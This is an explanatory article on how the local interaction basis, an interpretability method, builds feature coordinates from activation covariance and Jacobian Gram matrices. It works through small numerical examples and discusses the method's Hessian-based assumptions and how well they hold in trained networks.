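# How the local interaction basis is built from activations and Jacobians, and what it assumes

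## What the method looks for and the mathematics it uses

The local interaction basis (LIB) is a linear change of coordinates for a neural network's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. It is a method from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internals of trained networks to work out what algorithms they run. The goal is for each new coordinate to represent one *feature*, a quantity the network computes and uses, and for each feature to affect only a few features in the next layer.

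Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, introduced the local interaction basis (LIB) in *The Local Interaction Basis* in May 2024. They found it useful on two toy models, a small transformer that does modular addition and a small image classifier, but not on the two language models they tried. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), published the same month, explains the reasoning behind LIB and describes an earlier variant that measures a direction's effect on the network's final layer instead of the next one.

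### The trouble with single neurons

For each input, a layer outputs a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the activation vector, $\mathbf{f}$. Early work took the obvious approach of interpreting this vector neuron by neuron, partly following an old idea in neuroscience that the single neuron is the functional unit of the nervous system. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers then found single neurons to be "polysemantic", meaning that one neuron responds to several kinds of feature. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, had the same problem.

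An invented layer with two neurons shows how this can come about, and the same layer will serve for most of the mathematics below. Suppose the network keeps track of two unrelated yes-or-no properties of its input. Call them $p$ and $q$; each takes the value 3 for yes and −3 for no, and all four combinations are equally common. The two neurons output

$$f_1 = 4 + \tfrac{1}{3}(2p + q), \qquad f_2 = 4 + \tfrac{1}{3}(p + 2q).$$

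So the layer has four possible activation vectors: (7, 7), (5, 3), (3, 5) and (1, 1). Neuron 1 is hard to interpret on its own because it rises with $p$ and, less strongly, with $q$. The layer still contains both features, since $2f_1 - f_2$ equals $p + 4$ and $2f_2 - f_1$ equals $q + 4$, but they don't line up with individual neurons.

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and the formulas are not given in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues start from evidence that networks represent features linearly, as directions in the space of activations, and consider two ways this could work. In superposition, the layer might hold more features than it has dimensions, with each feature active only rarely. Or it might hold no more features than dimensions, in which case the features form a basis that isn't aligned with the neurons, as in the example. LIB assumes the second. Bushnaq and colleagues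 grant that some interpretability results support superposition and that mixtures of the two are possible, but they count superposition's greater complexity against it. Apollo Research's (2024) own summary, also titled *The Local Interaction Basis*, adds a more tactical reason, which is that the team wanted a bet "decorrelated" with the rest of the field's work.

### Bases, and why reading differs from writing

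A basis of a plane is a pair of vectors such that every point is a combination of the two in exactly one way. The two coefficients are the point's coordinates, and a change of basis gives the same point new coordinates. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) uses the example of a camera that records a ball at position (2, 2). Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the ball's coordinates to $(2\sqrt{2}, 0)$, although the ball has not moved. The camera's axes reflect only how someone set up the camera, and the neuron axes of a network may be about as arbitrary.

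A matrix carries out the change of coordinates. Each new coordinate is the dot product of one row of the matrix, called a *read-out* vector, with the old coordinates (multiply entry by entry, then add). In the two-neuron layer, the row (2, −1) extracts $p$ and the row (−1, 2) extracts $q$, up to the constant 4.

Adding the vector (2/3, 1/3) to the activations raises $p$ by 1 and leaves $q$ unchanged, because $2\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$ and $-\tfrac{2}{3} + 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = 0$. This is the *write-in* vector for $p$, and the one for $q$ is (1/3, 2/3). Adding a multiple of the read-out vector (2, −1) would change $q$ as well as $p$. For example, adding (2, −1) itself raises $p$ by 5 and lowers $q$ by 4.

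If the matrix $C$ takes activations to features, its rows are the read-out vectors and the columns of its inverse are the write-in vectors. For a rotation, the two sets are the same. LIB applies a rotation, a stretch and then another rotation, so its read-out vectors are generally not perpendicular and differ from its write-in vectors. "The direction of a LIB feature" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies which vector is meant.

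### Variance: covariance, eigenvectors, PCA and whitening

LIB first needs to know how the activations vary. Subtract the mean, (4, 4), from the four activation vectors to get (3, 3), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−3, −3). The variance of a neuron is the average of its squared centred values, here (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5 for each of the two. Their covariance is the average of the *products* of their centred values, (9 − 1 − 1 + 9)/4 = 4. It is positive because the neurons tend to go up and down together. The covariance matrix collects all of this:

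$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Multiplying $G$ by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9. Multiplying $G$ by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. These two eigenvectors are perpendicular. A symmetric matrix such as $G$ always has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, so it can be factorised as $G = U^T D U$, where the rows of $U$ are the eigenvectors scaled to length one and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues.

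Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the coordinate axes to line up with these eigenvectors. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes it as a change of basis that makes the covariance matrix diagonal. The new coordinates are uncorrelated, each eigenvalue is the variance along its own axis, and the total variance is unchanged (5 + 5 before, 9 + 1 after). Shlens opens with an example in which three cameras film a ball on a spring, producing six columns of numbers for one back-and-forth motion. PCA is the standard way to find that motion.

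PCA does not find $p$ and $q$. The principal components of the two-neuron layer are proportional to $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$. After centring, these equal $p + q$ and $(p - q)/3$, and each mixes the two features as thoroughly as the neurons did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives two general reasons why PCA on activations disappoints: variance alone misses much of the information of interest, and PCA forces its directions to be perpendicular when the underlying features may overlap. Here the read-out vectors (2, −1) and (−1, 2) are not perpendicular, so no rotation of the neuron axes could produce them.

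Whitening gets around the second difficulty by dividing each coordinate, after the PCA rotation, by its standard deviation (the square root of its variance), here 3 and 1. The four points move to $(\pm\sqrt{2}, 0)$ and $(0, \pm\sqrt{2})$. Every direction now has variance one, and no two perpendicular directions are correlated. Both properties still hold if the points are rotated by any angle. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) point out in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* that this freedom allows infinitely many whitening procedures, and they compare several criteria for choosing one. LIB chooses based on what the next layer does with the activations, which cannot be determined from the activations alone.

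### Influence: Jacobians, Gram matrices and singular values

The Jacobian, $J$, is the matrix of derivatives of one layer's outputs with respect to an earlier layer's activations. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) describes it by what it does: it maps small changes in a layer's activations to the resulting changes in the output. Let the layer after the two neurons compute

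$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2f_1 - f_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2f_2 - f_1 - 4),$$

where ReLU leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. For a layer of this kind, as *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) derives with the chain rule, the Jacobian is the weight matrix with each row multiplied by the slope of that neuron's activation function. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Here $h_1$ is on for all four inputs, while $h_2$ is on only when $q = 3$. So two of the inputs have one Jacobian and two have another:

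$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{or}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Jacobian $J$ varies with the input, so LIB averages the products $J^T J$ over the data to get the Jacobian Gram matrix $M$. Averaging $J$ itself would let positive and negative effects cancel. (A Gram matrix is a table of dot products. Entry $j, j'$ of $J^T J$ is the dot product of columns $j$ and $j'$ of $J$. The covariance matrix $G$ is also an averaged Gram matrix, built from centred activations, and the paper calls it a Gram matrix.) For a unit vector $\mathbf{v}$, $\mathbf{v}^T M \mathbf{v}$ is the next layer's mean squared response to a small step along $\mathbf{v}$, divided by the squared length of the step. The eigenvectors of $M$ with large eigenvalues are therefore the directions to which the next layer is most sensitive on average.

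The same matrix is also used outside LIB. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) computes it from 8,000 physics events to rank directions in a model's activations by their effect on one of the model's outputs. The paper keeps a direction only if it also appears in an independent part of the data.

LIB takes its derivatives with respect to the whitened coordinates, so that a unit step means one standard deviation whichever way it points. In those coordinates the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) of the example's Jacobian become roughly (2.12, 2.12) and (2.12, −2.12), which *are* perpendicular. With the second row present for only half the inputs,

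$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 6.75 & 2.25 \\ 2.25 & 6.75 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1) and eigenvalues 9 and 4.5. These eigenvalues are the *influences* of the two directions.

The paper usually describes this step as a singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). Take the matrix that sends $(x, y)$ to $(2y, x)$:

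$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^T A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $A$ doubles the length of (0, 1) and leaves the length of (1, 0) unchanged. These input directions are its right singular vectors, and the factors 2 and 1 are its singular values. The same two directions are the eigenvectors of $A^T A$, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values, 4 and 1. This relation holds for every matrix. If the Jacobians of all data points are stacked into one tall matrix (eight rows and two columns in the example, many millions of rows in a real network), its right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of the small matrix $M$, so computing them from $M$ is manageable. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest thinking of this as a PCA of all the Jacobian rows, without the centring. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) describes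 LIB as aligning directions in activation space with singular directions of the layer-to-layer Jacobian.

### The whole procedure

LIB starts at the network's last layer, which gets only steps 1 and 2 because nothing comes after it. Every earlier layer gets the full treatment:

1. Centre the activations by subtracting each neuron's mean ($H$).
2. Rotate to the principal components ($U$).
3. Drop the directions whose variance is practically zero.
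4. Whiten what remains, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. The matrix $(D^{1/2})^+$ does this and the dropping together.
5. Measure influence: differentiate the next layer's features with respect to the whitened coordinates at every data point, and average $J^T J$ to get $M$.
6. Rotate to the eigenvectors of $M$ ($V$, from $M = V^T \Lambda V$).
7. Drop the directions whose influence is practically zero.
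8. Rescale each remaining coordinate by the square root of its influence ($\Lambda^{1/2}$).
9. Go one layer earlier and repeat, with the features just found as the new "next layer".

Written as one matrix, to be read from right to left, the transformation of a layer is

$$C = \Lambda^{1/2}\, V\, (D^{1/2})^{+}\, U\, H,$$

and the features are $\hat{\mathbf{f}} = C\,\mathbf{f}$. The superscript + marks the pseudo-inverse. For a diagonal matrix this replaces each entry by its reciprocal but leaves zeros as zeros, so a direction with no variance disappears instead of causing a division by zero. (Anyone who checks this against the paper will find $V$ and $\Lambda^{1/2}$ in the opposite order in two equations of its appendix. The order above is that of its summary formula, and it is the one that scales each feature by its own influence.)

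If the layer after the two-neuron layer is the network's last, LIB gives two features with read-out vectors (2, −1) and about (−0.71, 1.41). The first feature is $p$. The second is $q$ divided by $\sqrt{2}$, because the neuron that depends on $q$ is off half the time. LIB therefore separates $p$ and $q$, which PCA mixed up, but the example suits it very well because $p$ and $q$ are uncorrelated. If they were correlated, the two rows of the Jacobian would not be perpendicular after whitening, and the eigenvectors of $M$, which are always perpendicular, could not match both rows.

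## Why activations and Jacobians are the two ingredients

LIB's measurements of variance and influence both come from asking which weights someone could change without changing what the network does. In the theory paper that accompanies LIB, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that trained networks have a great deal of this freedom to change weights, which they call degeneracy, and that it hides the structure that someone interpreting the network wants to see. For example, some pairs of weight matrices in an attention head affect the output only through their product, so infinitely many pairs implement the same head. They conjecture that a description of the network without such freedom would be easier to interpret.

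### The behavioural loss and its curvature

To call a change of weights harmless, one needs a measure of harm. The ordinary training loss is a poor one. Two networks can make different mistakes and still have the same average loss, and a network that hasn't finished training is not at a minimum, so some changes would lower its loss. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compare the changed network with the original one. Write $\theta^*$ for the trained weights and $\mathbf{f}_\theta(x)$ for the network's output on input $x$ with weights $\theta$. The *behavioural loss* over $n$ inputs is the mean squared difference between the two outputs:

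$$L_B(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \lVert \mathbf{f}_\theta(x) - \mathbf{f}_{\theta^*}(x)\rVert^2.$$

It is zero at the trained weights, and it is zero elsewhere only if the outputs match on every input in the data. (For language models they suggest replacing the squared difference with the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.)

Now change the weights by a small amount $\delta$. Each output changes by roughly its derivative times $\delta$, so the loss becomes

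$$L_B \approx \sum_{a,b} \mathcal{H}_{ab}\,\delta_a\delta_b, \qquad \mathcal{H}_{ab} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x\sum_k \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial\theta_a}\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial\theta_b},$$

where $k$ runs over the network's outputs. The matrix $\mathcal{H}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. (Strictly it is half the Hessian. The theory paper drops the factor of 2, which makes no difference to the eigenvectors. The curly letter keeps it apart from the centring step $H$.) A Hessian usually also contains second derivatives of the network's outputs, but each of these comes multiplied by the gap between output and target, and at $\theta^*$ that gap is zero. What remains is another Gram matrix, built from weight gradients, the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If a direction in weight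 space has eigenvalue zero, moving along it costs nothing to second order.

### From weight gradients to activations and Jacobians

Take the weight $W_{ij}$ from neuron $j$ in one layer to unit $i$ in the next. The unit first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the preactivation $p_i = \sum_j W_{ij} f_j$, and then applies its activation function. Raising $W_{ij}$ slightly raises $p_i$ in proportion to $f_j$, and the network's outputs respond to $p_i$ at the rate given by the Jacobian. So

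$$\frac{\partial f_k^{\text{final}}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial f_k^{\text{final}}}{\partial p_i}\; f_j.$$

In the two-neuron layer of the previous section, the unit $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2f_1 - f_2)$ is on for the activation vector (5, 3), with slope 1. The derivative of $h_1$ with respect to its second weight is therefore the slope times the second activation, 1 × 3 = 3. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes that this product form follows exactly from the chain rule, whereas other parts of this kind of theory are approximate.

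Weights can be free in two ways, one for each factor in the product. Suppose $f_2 = 2f_1$ on every input. Adding any multiple of (2, −1) to a next-layer unit's weights on $f_1$ and $f_2$ adds the same multiple of $2f_1 - f_2 = 0$ to its preactivation, so nothing changes downstream. This holds independently for each unit in the next layer, so one linear dependence among a layer's activations frees as many weight directions as the next layer has units.

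These directions are free for changes of any size, but only on that data, because an unusual input might not satisfy the dependence. Bushnaq and colleagues expect weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, to limit this problem by pushing weights that have no effect on the training data towards zero.

Dependences among the Jacobians also produce zero eigenvalues. Suppose that on every input the outputs respond identically to $p_1$ and $p_2$. Raising $p_1$ and lowering $p_2$ by the same small amount then leaves the outputs unchanged to first order. We can do this by adjusting only the weights leaving any one neuron of the earlier layer, so one dependence among the Jacobians gives as many zero eigenvalues as the *earlier* layer has neurons.

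However, a zero eigenvalue of this sort doesn't guarantee that moving along its eigenvector leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. If the network's output is $p^2$ and $p$ is 0 on all the data, the derivative is zero, yet shifting $p$ by $\delta$ changes the output by $\delta^2$ and the behavioural loss by $\delta^4$. The Hessian captures only second-order terms, so it misses this change.

Dependences in real networks are only approximate. If the activations along some direction have typical size $s$, changing the weights that read this direction by $\delta$ raises the loss by about $s^2\delta^2$, ignoring the size of the Jacobian. With $s = 0.01$ and a tolerance of 0.0001 in the loss, those weights can move by about 1. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count a direction as free when $s$ is below the square root of the tolerated loss. They say that how to choose the tolerance is an open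 problem.

### Splitting the Hessian

For two weights in the same layer, $W_{ij}$ and $W_{i'j'}$, the Hessian entry is

$$\mathcal{H}_{ij,i'j'} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x f_j f_{j'} \sum_k \frac{\partial f_k^{\text{final}}}{\partial p_i}\frac{\partial f_k^{\text{final}}}{\partial p_{i'}}.$$

Between two layers of 1,000 neurons there are a million weights, and so a million million of these entries. Bushnaq and colleagues make two assumptions to bring this under control. They assume that one can average the activation part and the Jacobian part separately and then multiply. They also assume that one can treat each layer separately, ignoring the Hessian entries that link weights in different layers. Within a layer this leaves

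$$\mathcal{H}_{ij,i'j'} \approx G_{jj'}\,K_{ii'}, \quad G_{jj'} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x f_j f_{j'}, \quad K_{ii'} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x\sum_k \frac{\partial f_k^{\text{final}}}{\partial p_i}\frac{\partial f_k^{\text{final}}}{\partial p_{i'}}.$$

$G$ is the activation Gram matrix (the theory paper doesn't centre it), and $K$ is a Jacobian Gram matrix for the next layer's preactivations. Each has a million entries.

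A matrix built this way, from every product of an entry of one matrix with an entry of another, is a Kronecker product. Each of its eigenvectors pairs an eigenvector of $G$ with an eigenvector of $K$, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs, which is zero only if one of them is zero. So under the two assumptions, every flat direction comes from the activations or the Jacobians, and examining $G$ and $K$ is enough to find them all.

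$G$ describes one layer and $K$ describes the input to the next, so the theory paper uses the weight matrix $W$ to express the Jacobians in terms of the activations. This gives $M = W^T K W$, which also has a zero eigenvalue for any direction that $W$ maps to zero. The goal of LIB is a basis in which $G$ and LIB's own next-layer version of $M$ are both diagonal.

Bushnaq and colleagues call these "strong assumptions" and suggest that a method without them might need an overcomplete basis, which has more features than the layer has dimensions.

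### When separate averages go wrong

Two inputs, A and B, are enough to break the assumption about averages. Let a single neuron have activation $f = 2$ on A and $f = 0$ on B, and let the network's output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(wf + 1)$ with $w = -1$. On A the preactivation is −1, so the ReLU is off and its slope is 0. On B the preactivation is 1 and the slope is 1. The neuron is thus active only where its Jacobian is zero. For the weight $w$, the exact Hessian entry and its approximation are

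$$\tfrac12\left(2^2\cdot 0^2 + 0^2\cdot 1^2\right) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12\left(2^2+0^2\right)\cdot\tfrac12\left(0^2+1^2\right) = 1.$$

The exact value is correct because $w$ can take any value below −0.5 without changing either output. Under the approximation, changing $w$ by 0.1 would increase the loss by 0.01.

Dropping the neuron would still be a mistake. The output is 0 on A only because the neuron is active there, and holding $f$ at 0 would make the output 1 on both inputs. A weight can be free even when the neuron's activation matters. Using the wrong Hessian causes LIB to keep the direction, which is the right result here.

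The approximation can also be too small. If the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(f - 1)$, the unit is on for A and off for B, and the neuron is active exactly where its Jacobian is nonzero. The exact entry is now 2, while the approximation is still 1. The gap widens as the shared activity becomes rarer. Suppose the neuron and the unit it feeds into are both active only on the same one input in 1,000. The exact average contains a factor of 1/1,000, but the approximation contains that factor twice, once in $G$ and once in $K$, so it understates the curvature by a factor of 1,000.

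Neither assumption can make a direction look exactly free when it isn't. If $G$ has a zero eigenvalue, the activations have no component along that direction on any input, and the exact Hessian is zero there too. The same reasoning applies to $K$. The risk is in dropping directions whose eigenvalues are small but nonzero. LIB measures a single neuron's influence as its variance times its mean squared derivative, so the rarity of a feature of the kind just described again lowers its score twice, once through each factor.

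### What separate layers leave out

Consider the smallest possible two-layer network, $y = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$, with both weights equal to 1 and a single input $x = 1$. Both weight gradients are 1, so

$$\mathcal{H} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalue zero along (1, −1): raise one weight, lower the other, and their product stays the same to first order. If one ignores the off-diagonal entries, which link the two layers, the identity matrix remains and the flat direction is gone. This isn't a contrived case. For any ReLU unit one can double the incoming weights (and bias) and halve the outgoing ones, so treating layers separately misses some freedom in every ReLU network.

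The theory paper describes a third source of degeneracy besides activations and Jacobians, which is a larger freedom of the same kind. Two ReLU units are *synchronized* if they are on for exactly the same inputs. On the data, such a pair acts as a small linear layer that turns on and off as a whole, so one can mix the units and undo the mixing in the next layer. For instance, adding half of unit 2's incoming weights to unit 1's and subtracting half of unit 1's outgoing weights from unit 2's leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A block of $s$ synchronized units gives up to $s^2$ free directions, counting the plain rescalings.

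LIB does not account for this source. Neither $G$ nor $M$ records which units switch on together, and the free directions involve two layers' weights at once. Bushnaq and colleagues show that one could use synchronization to remove at least one connection between layers for each degree of freedom it adds. But they consider the construction cumbersome to extend to approximate dependences, and they don't expect exact synchronization to be common in real models.

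### How well the split holds in trained networks

This separate averaging is older than LIB. Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced it in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* to speed up training, in a method usually known as K-FAC. They used it to approximate the Fisher information matrix, which is the Hessian of the behavioural loss when KL divergence measures the difference between outputs. They called it "a major approximation" that was unlikely to be exact under any realistic assumptions. They tested it on a small network with four hidden layers of 20 tanh units, partly trained to classify 16 × 16 images of handwritten digits, and found that it reproduced the coarse structure of the matrix.

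Martens and Grosse also worked out that the error consists of third- and fourth-order cumulants, statistics that vanish when the activations and gradients are jointly Gaussian. Summed over all pairs of weights in the middle four layers, the error was 2,894.4, and the bound calculated from the cumulants was 4,134.6. These figures support the explanation, but they are absolute totals, so they don't show that the error is small. In the two-input example, where a ReLU switches off whenever a neuron is active, the activations and gradients are far from jointly Gaussian.

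Martens and Grosse's results on separate layers give LIB less support. They found that the *inverse* of the Fisher matrix was roughly block-tridiagonal, meaning that each layer had strong links only to itself and its neighbours, but the Fisher matrix itself had no such structure. K-FAC needs the inverse, whereas the theory paper applies the assumption to the Hessian and cites this work in support. The finding is still relevant because a matrix and its inverse have the same eigenvectors, and the flattest directions dominate the inverse. But Martens and Grosse added damping before inverting, which raises the eigenvalues of those directions away from zero.

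A decade later, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much error each approximation adds. They trained small tanh networks on 8 × 8 images of digits, applied each approximate inverse to the training gradients, multiplied by the exact Hessian, and checked how far the result was from the gradient they had started with. One of their approximations, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one afresh. Comparing it with the others separates the error due to wrong directions from the error due to wrong sizes. For networks with depth 8 and width 16, the shares of the total error were:

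| Training epochs | Dropping the outputs' second derivatives | Separate layers | Separate averages: wrong directions | Separate averages: wrong sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5% | 6.7% | 29.6% | 60.2% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 12.6% | 26.8% | 58.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 8.3% | 50.7% | 41.0% |

The behavioural loss avoids the first of these errors. Separate averages account for 85 to 92 percent of the total. The directions, which matter most for choosing a basis, matched the true ones more closely as training went on and less closely in deeper networks. However, Hong and colleagues checked only the top fifth of the eigenvectors this way, and the directions LIB drops are at the bottom of the ranking.

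The small error the table shows for treating layers separately is partly misleading. Hong and colleagues also used each approximation to compute influence functions, which estimate how removing training examples would change a network's predictions, and compared the estimates with actual retraining. At 1,000 epochs, treating layers separately contributed about 8 percent of the curvature error but 47 percent of the lost accuracy in these estimates. The links between layers also grew strongly with depth. These results come from small fully connected networks, and Hong and colleagues caution that they may not carry over to transformers.

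In a transformer, the split requires a further approximation because the same weights act on every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) drops the curvature that links different tokens, then replaces each token's curvature with an average. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses EK-FAC on the fully connected layers of language models, states that activations and gradients are not independent in practice.

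The full Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so at that scale researchers can only test the split indirectly, by checking whether it is useful. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, including Bushnaq, did this with OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They estimated the activation and gradient matrices from about 20 million tokens and ranked the components of the weight matrices by the product of their activation and gradient eigenvalues. In three late layers they kept the top components that made up 60 percent of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

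The edit reduced the share of a set of memorized training passages that the model completed word for word from 99.9 percent to 3.4 percent. The model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.04 to 22.84, and its scores on logical reasoning tests were 95 to 106 percent of the originals. So the ranking does reflect something real about the model. It is less clear how much the activation–gradient split contributed, because a simpler edit based on the singular values of the weights, without activations or gradients, did about as well (3.0 percent and a perplexity of 22.49). The split had a clearer advantage in an image classifier trained with some wrong labels. The classifier gave the correct label for 66.5 percent of the mislabelled training images after the curvature edit, compared with 58.9 percent after the simpler edit.

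The more worrying result for LIB is that the deleted components also supported other abilities. The edited model kept only 66 to 74 percent of its original score on mathematics, and its recall of some uncommon facts, such as who runs a given company, fell by 78 percent. Evidently, a model can still use a direction with low average curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that averaging over the data hides directions that matter a great deal for a few inputs but differ from input to input. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, avoid that average by decomposing the gradients of individual inputs, because they expect a subset of the data to leave more weight directions free than the full set does. In a toy network that represents five features in two dimensions, their method recovered one weight component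 per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19 percent.

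## Centring, dropping and whitening the activations

LIB changes a layer's basis in two stages. The first uses only the activations. It removes directions that hardly vary and puts the others on the same scale. Bushnaq and colleagues treat it mainly as preparation for the second stage, which uses Jacobians and which Apollo Research calls "the key new ingredient". However, the second stage cannot recover a direction that the first removed by mistake.

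### A constant coordinate

A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias and applies an activation function. LIB also needs to subtract the mean from the activations. A matrix can't add a bias or subtract a mean, because a matrix always maps zero to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues get around this by giving every activation vector an extra coordinate that always equals 1:

$$\mathbf{f} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ \mathbf{f}_{\text{orig}} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ \mathbf{b}_{\text{orig}} & W_{\text{orig}} \end{pmatrix}.$$

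The bias is now just the weight on the constant coordinate, and the top row passes the 1 on to the next layer. (This works as written for ReLU, since ReLU(1) = 1. GELU, the smoother activation function in GPT-2, turns 1 into about 0.84, so there the constant has to skip the activation function.) In the two-neuron example, the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2f_1 - f_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2f_2 - f_1 - 4)$, so its biases are 0 and −4 and the full weight matrix is

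$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & -1 \\ -4 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Folding in the biases also helps after LIB has found the basis, when Bushnaq and colleagues measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact. They use integrated gradients, which divides an output among the inputs by adding up derivatives as the inputs grow from zero to their actual values. The shares add up to the output minus the output at zero input, so they add up to the whole output if zero input gives zero output. The documentation of the published code, *rib (LIB)*, lists folding as a required step for this reason.

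### Centring

With the constant in place, a matrix $H$ can do the centring. Its entries are

$$H_{jj'} = \delta_{jj'} - \mathbb{E}(f_j)\,\delta_{0j'},$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if its two indices are equal and 0 otherwise, coordinate 0 is the constant, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. Both neurons in the example have mean 4, so

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ -4 & 1 & 0 \\ -4 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

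The second row gives $-4 \cdot 1 + f_1$, which is the centred activation. (Applied to the constant itself, the formula gives 1 − 1 = 0 and would delete it. It is evidently meant only for the other coordinates, because the pseudocode leaves the constant out of both eigendecompositions and the text says to keep it "isolated and unchanged".)

Centring doesn't change what the network computes, because the next layer's biases absorb the means. If $g_1 = f_1 - 4$ and $g_2 = f_2 - 4$, the two units become $\mathrm{ReLU}(4 + 2g_1 - g_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2g_2 - g_1)$. The biases change from 0 and −4 to 4 and 0.

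When LIB drops a direction, it fixes that direction at its mean, not at zero. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every input and a unit in the next layer takes it as input with weight 2. The neuron has no variance, so LIB drops it, but its contribution of 10 remains in the unit's bias.

Without centring, a large mean would look like large variation. In the two-neuron layer, the average of $f_1^2$ is (49 + 25 + 9 + 1)/4 = 21 and the average of $f_1 f_2$ is 20, so the uncentred matrix for the two neurons has eigenvalues 41 and 1, while the centred one has 9 and 1. The extra 32 is the squared length of the mean vector (4, 4), which is the same for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues use uncentred activations in their theory paper, but they include the constant coordinate, so they find the same exact dependences. For example, a neuron stuck at 5 is five times the constant.

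### Dropping and rescaling, with an example

After centring come the rotation $U$ to the principal components and the matrix $(D^{1/2})^+$, which drops and whitens. Consider a layer with three neurons whose activations are already centred and uncorrelated. The first, $f_1$, is 2 or −2 and has variance 4. The second, $f_2$, is 1 or −1 and has variance 1. All four combinations are equally common. The third, $f_3$, is 0 on every input in the data. The next layer is linear:

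$$y_1 = f_1 + 2f_2 + 10f_3, \qquad y_2 = 0.5f_1 - f_2.$$

Since the activations are uncorrelated, $G$ is already diagonal and $U$ can be the identity. The rest is

$$G = D = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (D^{1/2})^+ = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The whitened activations are $\tilde f_1 = f_1/2$ and $\tilde f_2 = f_2$. The third neuron is gone, even though its weight of 10 is by far the largest. In the new coordinates,

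$$y_1 = 2\tilde f_1 + 2\tilde f_2, \qquad y_2 = \tilde f_1 - \tilde f_2.$$

Dividing an activation by its standard deviation means multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. Each new weight measures how much a neuron typically moves an output. The two neurons affect $y_1$ equally, even though their original weights were 1 and 2. The second transformation will rotate these two coordinates.

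### Irrelevant on which data?

Removing $f_3$ is harmless for every input where $f_3 = 0$. But on a new input with $f_3 = 1$, the network's $y_1$ would shift by 10, whereas it stays between −4 and 4 on the original data. The LIB description would miss this shift, because $G$ contains no information about weights and LIB drops the third coordinate before taking derivatives.

This could happen if the dataset leaves out some kind of input that the network can handle. For example, $f_3$ might respond only to Korean text when the dataset is all English. It also happens if there is too little data. After centring, $n$ activation vectors span at most $n - 1$ dimensions, so a layer with 768 dimensions, like the main layers of GPT-2 small, must have directions that look dead if there are fewer than 769 vectors.

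The modular addition task has 12,769 possible inputs, and Bushnaq and colleagues computed the basis on the same 30 percent that they used to train the network. In the model they present in most detail, they could then delete most of the interactions between features while keeping accuracy on the remaining inputs above 99.9 percent. The basis therefore carries over to new inputs of the same kind, but the task has no other kind on which to test it.

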